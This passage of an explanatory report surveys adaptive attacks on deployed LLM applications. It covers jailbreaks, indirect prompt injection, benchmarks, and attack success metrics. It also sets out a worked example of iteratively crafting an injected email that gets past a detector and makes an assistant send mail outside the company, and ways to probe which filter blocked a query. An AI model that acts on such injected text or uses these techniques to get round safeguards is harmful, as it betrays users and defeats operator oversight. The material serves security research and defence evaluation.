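# Adaptive Attacks on Deployed LLM Applications

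## How an LLM application is built and what attackers want from it

In an adaptive attack on a large language model (LLM) application, an attacker tries to make the application act against the wishes of its owner or user, using methods designed to beat its particular defences. An LLM is a program that continues text. Companies connect it to instructions, data sources, software tools and filters, and offer the result as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an office helper. Attackers target the whole system, including its defences. Some write manipulative text by hand. Others compute their inputs from a model's internals, or develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Many applications can also send mail, move money or run code, so a successful attack may trigger one of these actions as well as produce forbidden text.

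### One request through an email assistant

A company might give its staff an email assistant that can open messages, search the user's files and send mail. Before commercial products of this kind had launched, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) built a similar mock-up in *Not what you've signed up for*. It could read and send email and look up contacts.

A user, Dana, asks the assistant to find the March invoice from a printing firm and send it to accounts. The application places a system prompt in front of her message. The developer uses this prompt to describe the assistant's job, list the tools and set rules, such as a ban on sending mail outside the company. An input detector, a separate classifier, checks Dana's message and blocks it if it resembles an attack.

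The model then generates a tool call, which is a line of text that names a function and its arguments. In this case, the call is a search for the invoice. The model cannot open files itself, so ordinary code parses the line, runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and generates a call to open the printing firm's email, and after that a call to send the invoice to accounts. Finally, it writes a short confirmation for Dana, which an output detector may check before it appears on her screen.

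An agent here is an LLM application that repeats a cycle of steps until it finishes its task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves background documents (optional), plans (optional), generates a tool call, executes it, and adds the result to its context, which is the accumulated text the model takes as input.

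The placement of detectors matters because one that checks only Dana's message won't scan the printing firm's email, which also reaches the model. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a classifier that scanned every tool result and halted the agent whenever it flagged something. Its many false alarms made the agent markedly less useful. Besides using detectors, developers label untrusted text, restrict which tools the model can call and train models to resist attacks.

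### Tokens, embeddings, probabilities and gradients

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Every token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that the network takes as input. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation, and this loop produces tool calls as well as prose. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token; otherwise it draws at random, weighted by the probabilities.

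An attacker who wants a particular output can express progress towards it as a single number. Write x for the input and t for the output the attacker is after. The probability of t given x, f(t | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give the loss that one common attack tries to make small:

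L = −log f(t | x)

Suppose t has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02, using natural logarithms. If a change to the input raises the product to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

The attacker uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. For each number in the input's embeddings, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Developers also use gradients to train models, but they adjust the model's weights (its learned parameters), while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts as embeddings can, so a slightly changed embedding is usually a list of numbers that matches no token. Computing a gradient also requires the weights, and attackers of commercial products often see much less, sometimes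 only whether an attempt succeeded.

### Why instructions and data share one sequence

When the assistant generates the call that sends Dana's invoice, its input holds the developer's rules, Dana's request and the printing firm's email in a single sequence of tokens, separated by special tokens called role tags. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message, and to use the information in tool results without following instructions in them. The effect of the tags depends on what the model learned in training, and no separate mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in the email as an instruction.

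Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries cured this by passing the typed value separately, so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no place to apply the same cure, because they only predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them manipulates into acting on their behalf. Dana's assistant fits this description because it can open files of hers that the printing firm cannot.

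Greshake and colleagues introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which the attacker plants instructions in content that an application is likely to retrieve. The attacker needs no access to the application itself. They argued that when an application retrieves text, processing untrusted content is like running untrusted code. They tested the attack on their own mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Instructions in a web page's hidden comments changed Bing Chat's answers when a user had the page open beside the chat. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block comparable text that came from a web page. In a mock email client, an incoming message caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, so the attack spread like a worm. These examples, many of which used mock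 tools and prepared content, showed that the attack is possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often it works.

Role tags are weak because the role a model internally assigns to a passage depends much more on how the passage sounds than on its tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured this by wrapping identical passages of web text in different role tags and training a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran it on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the reasoning tokens an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with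 the whole conversation labelled as user text.

Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% among the attempts with the least measured confusion to 70% among those with the most. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated. Success fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier needs a model's activations, which outsiders can read only in models with public weights, so the evidence from activations does not cover closed commercial models.

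### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its developer forbids. The user is the attacker, and the harm falls on the developer or on third parties. For example, Dana might try to jailbreak her assistant into writing a phishing email. Someone would have to read the reply to decide whether she had succeeded.

A prompt injection is text that makes the model follow someone other than its developer or user. Here the attacker is an outsider and Dana is the victim. The attack succeeds when the application acts on the injected text. For example, a sentence in the printing firm's email might cause the assistant to send a blank test message to an address Dana has never heard of. A filter for harmful content would miss this, because the message contains nothing offensive and sending mail is the assistant's job. An injection is indirect when the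 text arrives in content that the application reads, as in this example, and direct when it arrives in the user's own message, for instance because Dana pasted in a passage to which a website had secretly added instructions.

According to Greshake and colleagues, outsiders may attack such an application to steal data, commit fraud, break into systems, spread malware, manipulate its answers or make it unavailable. An injected email might make Dana's assistant leak a contract, misreport what a rival supplier wrote, or stop working. Of the 37 papers on injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 studied attacks on integrity, which divert the application from its proper task or falsify its output. Four studied attacks on confidential data, and two studied attempts to disable the application. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are weak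 evidence of what criminals do.

The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking is harder to draw when users attack their own assistants. Suppose Dana wants to send a company file to her private address, which the operator's rule forbids. She emails herself an instruction to forward the file, then asks the assistant to deal with her inbox. This is technically an indirect prompt injection, but it is also a jailbreak, because the user is attacking the operator and succeeds if the assistant breaks the operator's rule.

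Specialists disagree on such cases. Willison (2024), the developer who named prompt injection, insists that it differs from jailbreaking. He defines an injection as an attack that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and a jailbreak as one that tries to subvert safety filters built into the model (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By these definitions, Dana's trick is an injection because the rule she breaks belongs to the application. Debenedetti and colleagues call any user input that overrides the system prompt a direct injection. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as an injection only if the text impersonates a more privileged role. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts a dispute among practitioners over whether an attack with invisible text was prompt injection at all.

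It is safest to record how the text got in separately from who benefits, because both affect which defences work. If the assistant asks Dana to confirm every outgoing email, the printing firm's trick will probably fail, but Dana's own will succeed because she will confirm the email herself. A check in ordinary code that blocks email to outside addresses stops both.

### How testers measure success

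Jailbreak tests start from a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. HarmBench has 510 such requests, which its developers call behaviours. Of these, 400 are in text and 110 involve an image. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more test cases, the target model replies to them, and a judge decides whether each reply exhibits the behaviour. For most behaviours, the judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for this task. It counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if the result is faulty, such as a malicious program that would not run, because the aim is to measure whether the model's safeguards held rather than its skill.

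*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviours and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that illegally misused donations. The pairs expose a defence that scores well by refusing everything. The paper formally defines the attacker's task as finding any sequence of tokens P such that the judge, given the model's reply to P and the harmful goal G, returns "true". This definition depends on an accurate judge, so the paper compares six candidates on 300 labelled examples. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, agreed with the human majority 90.7% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple rule that searched replies for set phrases.

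Prompt injection needs a different kind of test because the harm comes from the actions an application takes. AgentDojo simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a stored state, tools that read and change it, user tasks such as summarising a day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Placeholders in emails, files and web pages mark where the attacker's text goes. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The office suite, which closely resembles Dana's assistant, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, making 240 pairs. The four workplaces together had 629 pairs in the 2024 version, and AgentDojo has since grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers still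 rely on it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers on its four workplaces.

AgentDojo uses fixed code to judge the outcome of each run. The code inspects the state afterwards and determines, for instance, whether an email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge. They report how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

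The last of these is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or of attack goals that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues write it for a single behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the test cases, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to the i-th, and c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in that reply and 0 if not. In AgentDojo the same fraction runs over pairs of user task and injection task. The choice of unit can change the figure enormously. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and exactly one in ten works every time, the ASR is 10% of attempts and 100% of goals.

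A low ASR does not necessarily mean that an application is safe. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker tries to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. This attack never succeeded against GPT-4o in 2024, often because the agent did only one of the two. Weaker models in that study often looked more secure because they made mistakes carrying out the attacker's task. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies collected up to May 2026, therefore treats an ASR as a property of the whole test configuration: the model, attack, defence, sample of prompts and judge.

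## What makes an attack adaptive

An attack is adaptive to the extent that someone has designed or adjusted it to counter the specific defence. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker developed the attack. For example, one tester might paste last year's injections into an email, while another studies the detector for a week and writes new ones. If both report a 3% success rate, the second result is much better evidence that the defence works.

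### Degrees of adaptation

Suppose Dana's company adds a detector that scans every incoming email before the assistant's model processes it. The easiest test is to paste a fixed list of old attacks into emails, one by one. This is a static attack because it doesn't depend on the detector. AgentDojo's standard attack is also static. The tester inserts the attacker's goal into a single template, whose wording stays the same whatever the defence.

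A generic optimiser, run as published, at least produces new text for each target. The usual choice is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to swap tokens in a short string until the model becomes likely to start a compliant reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts a run at 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to tune about 20 tokens. But GCG's loss covers only the model's reply, so the search may settle on a string that the detector blocks immediately.

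Other attacks adjust using signals from the whole target. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch et al., 2026) calls these *adapting* attacks. Its own example, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a language model to write jailbreaks. The attacking model writes prompts, the target replies, and a judge scores each reply for harmfulness. Training then makes prompts like the high-scoring ones more probable. A blocked prompt earns a low score, so the attacker can adjust to a detector without knowing it exists.

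Limbach and colleagues compared GCG and IHO on 60 harmful behaviours, with 512 attempts at each. Against Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 53% of the behaviours and IHO on 73%. Once the model had Circuit Breakers, a defence that developers add through extra training, GCG succeeded on none and IHO on 62%. With a separate detector as well, GCG no longer applied, while IHO still succeeded on 35%. An automated judge produced these figures, and a human check lowered IHO's success rate, especially against Circuit Breakers.

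An attacker can also design an attack around the defence's mechanism. A defence called MELON runs an agent twice on the same tool results, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise them. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON assumes that injected text caused it. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that applies only when the task is not a summary.

Sometimes very little redesign is enough. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% ASR against both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

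Limbach and colleagues use *adaptive* only for attacks that people design by hand for one defence. Nasr and colleagues also use it for search programs that adjust to a defended target. The broader usage is more practical because the attacker fits the attack to the defence in both cases.

### Attacks that succeed without knowing the defence

Nasr and colleagues ran a search program against MELON without giving it any information about the defence. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the program succeeded in 76% of the AgentDojo scenarios they used. By chance, it found injections that triggered the malicious tool call only in the run with the user's real request. When the researchers gave it MELON's paper and implementation, it quickly found this conditional approach and succeeded in 95%. The search was adaptive even without that information, because it tested candidate injections on the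 defended agent and built on those that did best.

The detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives each input an anomaly score and flags those beyond a threshold. The paper tests it with a 2024 jailbreak method that searches for text the model will not refuse and never uses the anomaly score. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful behaviours with Llama-3-8B and 94% with a small Qwen model, and the detector flagged none of them. This attack was adaptive towards the model but not towards the detector. Success alone doesn't show that an attack is adaptive, because that depends on how the attacker produced it and which component they designed it to defeat.

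The distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks matters most when an attack fails. If an attacker who ignores the detector gets past it, one who knows about it can use the same text, but if the first attacker fails, the better-informed one may still succeed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* claims only to detect non-adaptive inputs.

Adaptation doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence, raised the ASR against most defences that had stopped a static attack. In a few cases its ASR was lower than the static attack's, mostly against defences that were already weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends running many attacks and counting the best result for each test input. If one attack succeeds on half the goals and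 another on the other half, each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can use both reaches 100%.

### Lessons from image classifiers

That advice came from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Nasr and colleagues trace the standard behind it to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

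Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless to an attacker but didn't eliminate the images that could fool the model.

One of the seven defences recoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. The defence's developers had built an attack for these codes, but the classifier still labelled 50% of images correctly under that attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier with the real code but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, which reduced accuracy to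 0%. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker may know and do. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

Almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still found stronger attacks on all 13 defences they studied. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out what to change for the new one. Others had designed an attack for their own defence but aimed it badly. For example,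 one defence gave each class of image its own detector and rejected an image if the predicted class's detector gave it a low score. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the predicted class's detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues targeted that detector, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

They concluded that no automated tool can replace an attack that a person designs for the defence. AutoAttack, the leading automated attack at the time, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. Limbach and colleagues, by contrast, credit AutoAttack with largely settling how to test image classifiers, and they hope IHO can do the same for jailbreaks. An automated attack is useful as a minimum test because a defence that it breaks needs no further testing, but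 someone still has to look for the particular weakness of a defence that survives.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues published their paper in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. They found that most developers of LLM defences had gone back to testing with fixed lists of prompts or generic optimisers with small budgets. They described a loop that existing attacks share rather than proposing a fundamentally new attack. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. Gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search programs and human testers all follow these steps.

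Suppose an attacker wants Dana's assistant to send a blank test message to an outside address. The attacker has set up a copy of the assistant and can see what it does and whether the detector blocks an email. For the first round, the attacker proposes three passages to hide in the printing firm's invoice email. One is a blunt order, one describes the test message as a routine office procedure, and one is a friendly request from a clerk.

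The attacker asks the copy to find the invoice and scores each result from 1 to 10. The detector blocks the order, which gets a 1. The friendly request gets past the detector, but the assistant only mentions it in its answer, so it gets a 3. The procedure also gets past the detector, and the assistant offers to send the message, so it gets a 6. The attacker keeps the two passages that weren't blocked and notes that the detector seems to react to commands.

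In the second round, the three new candidates keep the procedure but use the clerk's milder tone, and they differ in how closely they connect the message to the invoice. Two get no further than before. The third gets the assistant to send the blank message, which the attacker finds in the copy's outbox.

Without intermediate scores, all three passages in the first round would have looked equally bad to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues had a separate model grade attempts from 1 to 10 in their search attack, because knowing only whether each attempt had succeeded would have reduced the search to random guessing. But an attacker can raise a score without making real progress. Their reinforcement-learning attacker found that repeating the target phrase many times earned a high score against StruQ, a model trained to resist injections, but that score was no real evidence about the defence.

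How well the loop adapts depends on what the attacker knows when scoring and proposing. An attack can adapt using only scores from the defended assistant, but a description of the defence lets the attacker design proposals around its mechanism. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper. The model thus did some of the design work that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do.

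### The case for adaptive testing

Adaptive testing is based on the premise that security is a worst-case property. An attacker chooses which email to send Dana, so the average result over many emails is a poor measure of her safety. Nasr and colleagues therefore want developers to test a defence against the strongest attacker, who knows its design and has ample computing power.

Few real attackers fit that description. Many have small budgets and don't know which defences they face, and a provider can ban them. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary experiments, even though they had been granted research access for such testing.

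A small budget is often enough, though. When Nasr and colleagues attacked agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 14 and 46 for each of seven defences, counting only scenarios where the attack eventually succeeded. Attackers may not need to know the defence's design either, given the 76% ASR against MELON. Bans work best against people who attack through their own accounts. The printing firm needs no account with Dana's provider to send her an email, and it can practise on another system. Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on an open-weight Qwen model and then used it against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a content filter. IHO succeeded on 92.5% of the behaviours, according to the automated judge.

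Lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) points out that an attacker who sees only an application's ordinary answers can't easily tell whether an injection survived. The printing firm wouldn't even see the answer, because it goes to Dana. Tests of the paper's own defence included attackers with different amounts of information, and none authorised an action. But the trial was small, with 30 scenarios and an attack budget of 10. The worst case is still the right standard for judging whether a defence is robust, but it poorly predicts how often attackers will succeed against a particular company.

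Static tests fall short of that standard because they sample past attacks. People collected those attacks because they worked on earlier models, and newer models may resist them without any added defence. *AutoDojo* reports an ASR of 0.3% for a static attack on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence added to that model starts with a nearly perfect score. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's template never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while their search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a filter that stored the test list and blocked exact matches would have a static ASR of zero but provide almost no security.

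Old attacks are still worth testing, because many criminals will reuse them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends testing a defence with attacks that the developers held back while building it, to measure how well it generalises across a stated range. It also recommends a new adaptive attack, to check whether the defence has only moved the weakness elsewhere.

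A low static ASR therefore does not show robustness, and static tests may even rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist injections, ACT and BCT. On one static benchmark with GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looked far better, with an ASR of 4.4% compared with 29.6% for ACT. Against an attacker trained separately on each defended model, BCT did worse, with an ASR of 57.4% compared with 37.0% for ACT.

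Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between static and adaptive attack success rates (ASRs). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive ASRs of up to 50% for defences with low static ASRs. But the static figures cover 420 cases, while the adaptive ones cover 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so part of the difference may reflect the choice of cases.

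One successful adaptive attack refutes a claim of robustness. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. But a defence that only makes attacks take more work can still be worth having. If Dana's detector forces an attacker to spend a week on an email that would otherwise take five minutes, most attackers will probably choose another target.

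Athalye and colleagues do not consider a defence more robust if it only trivially increases the time needed to compute an attack, such as from one second to ten. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of defences that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. They allow that a defence could count as robust if breaking it required more computation than current technology can deliver, as breaking a good cipher does.

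Between those extremes, whether the extra cost is useful depends on what the attacker stands to gain. The company would need to make a limited claim, such as that an attacker with text-only access and 1,000 queries will succeed on fewer than 5% of goals. Success on a tenth of the goals within that budget would refute the claim, but a single success would not. Such claims are hard to check against Nasr and colleagues' results because, as Limbach and colleagues complain, the attacks behind those results are closed-source, require a lot of computation and need manual changes for each defence.

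Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Failed attacks may only mean that the tester missed the one that works, so the most a tester can do is try hard to break the defence and fail.

Some failures are still more informative than others. After Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the defence that uses one detector per class, they gave reasons to think accuracy would not fall much further. The defence was simple, there was no sign that its gradients were hidden, and their attack was simple enough to make mistakes unlikely. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. A tester of Dana's assistant should first confirm that the attack works with the detector off, then check whether more queries still produce new successes with the detector on.

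An application's design can sometimes make an attack impossible. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because in most of the scenarios they chose, an injection could not change which tools such an agent called. The guarantee covers only what the design controls, and these agents can handle fewer kinds of task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that developers who place defences outside the model still report most of their security results on static benchmarks. A few have attacked their own systems, but the field has no standard, independent test in which the attacker knows the defence.

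## How much of the system the attacker can see

Researchers often call an attacker "black-box", meaning roughly that the attacker can't look inside the model. The label conflates three things that vary independently. Access is what the attacker gets back from each query. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target, such as its system prompt, tools and defences. Budget is how many queries the attacker can make and how much computation, money and human time they can use.

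A paper could use "black-box" for an attacker who knows little about the system or for one who has little access to it. Suppose two people want to attack Dana's email assistant. One used to work for the company that built it and remembers the system prompt and the detector's design, but can only send Dana emails and never sees what happens to them. The other is a stranger who knows nothing about the design but has an account on the same product, and can send it messages all day and read the replies.

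Published definitions mix the three in different ways. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives its black-box attacker repeated queries and text replies but no knowledge of the system prompt. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the black-box attacker submits a single prompt and cannot adapt over several turns, which is mostly a limit on budget. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of system prompt extraction, states its assumptions more clearly. Its attacker knows only that the target is a language model behind a chat interface, can send any text and read the reply, and faces rate limits and costs.

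An attack can also require little money but a lot of time and special access. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated the detectors guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. The researchers learned only whether each query raised a flag. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries on Anthropic's detectors, and about $210 and 800,000 queries on OpenAI's. Many attackers could afford that, but the researchers also took months to develop the method and used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who raised that many flags would probably lose the account long before the attack finished.

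### Five levels of access

Access is easier to compare when each level is named after the signal that the attacker receives.

| Level | What the attacker gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | The weights, and so the ability to compute gradients | Gradient-guided search and soft prompts (optimised vectors in place of words), as well as the methods below |
| Score access | Numbers such as token probabilities or a detector's confidence, but not the weights | Search that keeps any change that improves the number, however slightly |
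| Text-only access | The target's replies and visible actions | Rewriting by people or models that read the replies, and training an attacking model on a judge's grades |
| Yes/no access | Only whether an attempt was blocked or succeeded | Repeated sampling, and search based on many pass-or-fail results |
| Transfer-only access | No feedback from the target | Text prepared in advance, often on a surrogate model that the attacker controls |

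Dana has text-only access to her own assistant. The developer who built it may have score access to the model, if the provider returns token probabilities. The printing firm usually has transfer-only access, because it sends an email and gets no reply. It can gain yes/no access by injecting text that requests a blank test message to its own address. If the message arrives, the firm knows the injection worked, but if nothing arrives, it can't tell what went wrong.

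### Why "grey-box" is ambiguous

Papers use "grey-box" for almost anything between full access and none. Hong and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees limited signals such as log probabilities. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who can observe the model's replies, and keeps "black-box" for one who can only supply input. Someone chatting with a commercial bot is therefore black-box by the first definition and grey-box by the second. Li and colleagues are not fully consistent, since their introduction associates white-box and grey-box attacks with gradients and logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

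Other papers use "grey-box" to describe the attacker's knowledge or position. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its weights. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives compromised insiders and supply chains as grey-box examples.

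Papers also use different labels for the same signal. Hong and colleagues call an attacker who sees logits grey-box, Nasr and colleagues call this setting "Blackbox (with logits)", and *MechAudit-40* (2026), an audit of 40 attack mechanisms, counts it as white-box. In this report's terms, it is score access. Li and colleagues use "grey-box" for text-only access, but their own attack needs only transfer-only access, since they develop it without querying the victim. Two "black-box" success rates are comparable only if the attackers received the same signal and had similar knowledge and budgets.

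### Probing one component at a time

An attacker may see more of one component of an application than of another, so a single level of access rarely describes the whole application. If Dana's assistant runs on a model with public weights, for example, an attacker can have white-box access to the model but see only the yes/no decisions of the detector in front of it.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) considers a pipeline with an input detector, a model and an output detector, and describes the attacker's access to it along two axes. *Opacity* is how little the attacker can see of each component's workings. A fully opaque detector returns only "accept" or "reject", while a transparent one exposes its scores and gradients. *Separability* is how far the attacker can test each component on its own.

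Under separable access, the attacker can run any component on any input. This is unrealistic for a complete product, because an attacker who could run the bare model would not need to defeat its detectors. But providers sometimes offer a detector as a separate service, as OpenAI does with its Moderation API, and attackers can practise on it. Under semi-separable access, every query passes through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which component stopped it. Under inseparable access, the attacker learns only how the application as a whole responded.

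Attackers can identify which component blocked a query even when the provider doesn't name it. A detector may trigger the same message every time, whereas a model's refusals vary in wording. Response time is another clue, since an input detector can reject a query before the model generates anything.

The attacker uses this information to decide what to change. Suppose Dana's assistant rejects an email containing injected text and gives no reason. If the input detector caught it, the attacker should disguise the text better. If the model read the text and ignored it, the attacker needs a more convincing pretext, and more disguise might make the text harder for the model to follow. An attacker who can't tell these cases apart will waste attempts on the wrong problem and may undo something that already worked.

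McKenzie and colleagues' main attack depends on this distinction. They first search for text that gets past the input detector, because they can't see how the output detector would react to a query that the input detector rejects. They then keep that text and search for text that gets past the output detector. The attack succeeded on 71% of a set of harmful requests and took 507 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or around $1,000, not counting their earlier trials of different settings.

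They recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write the refusal when a detector blocks a query. To hide differences in timing, they suggest running every query through all the stages even after one has flagged it, which means the provider pays to generate answers that users never see.

### Why partial feedback saves so many attempts

Suppose that an injected passage makes Dana's assistant send the blank test message only if the attacker gets four things right: the wording, the format, the stated reason and the position in the email. Each guess at one of these is right once in 20 tries, independently of the others. If the attacker sees only full success, all four guesses must be right in the same attempt. The probability of that is

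(1/20)⁴ = 1/160,000

so the attacker needs 160,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can confirm each choice before moving to the next, each takes 20 attempts on average and all four take 80.

Knowing which component refused gives a result between these two. If the wording and format determine whether the email gets past the detector, and the reason and position determine whether the model acts on it, an attacker who can see when an email has passed the detector needs 20 × 20 = 400 attempts to pass it and another 400 for the other two choices, or 800 in total. At 1,000 queries a day, 800 attempts would take less than a day, while 160,000 would take more than five months.

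In practice, an attacker's choices are seldom independent. McKenzie and colleagues found that text that got past their detectors also made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant to the request. An attacker who makes one choice early may have to revise it later, and so may save less effort than the calculation suggests.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how much attackers gain from seeing more of a model's output. Attackers tried to extract system prompts, jailbreak the models and recover text that a model had been made to forget. Across seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, they needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full written reasoning.

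Kaneko and Baldwin relate these costs to the information in each reply. Let T be the hidden fact that the attacker wants to learn, such as whether an attack succeeds, and let Z be everything the attacker observes from one query. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about T on average. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, the formula for the number of queries is

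N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

With ε at 1% and a tenth of a bit per query, an attack needs about 66 queries (N), and doubling the information per query halves that number. The attacks that used the replies to choose their next query followed this pattern closely. Repeated paraphrasing gained nothing from access to the logits because it ignores the replies.

The paper presents the formula as a strict minimum, but it fails in a simple case. A reply that completely settles a yes/no question carries at most one bit, and a single query is enough, yet the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven queries at an ε of 1%. It is safer to treat the formula as a rule of thumb that fits the paper's measurements. The query counts also come from models that are now old, and the attacks were capped at 2,000 queries.

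### What deployed products reveal

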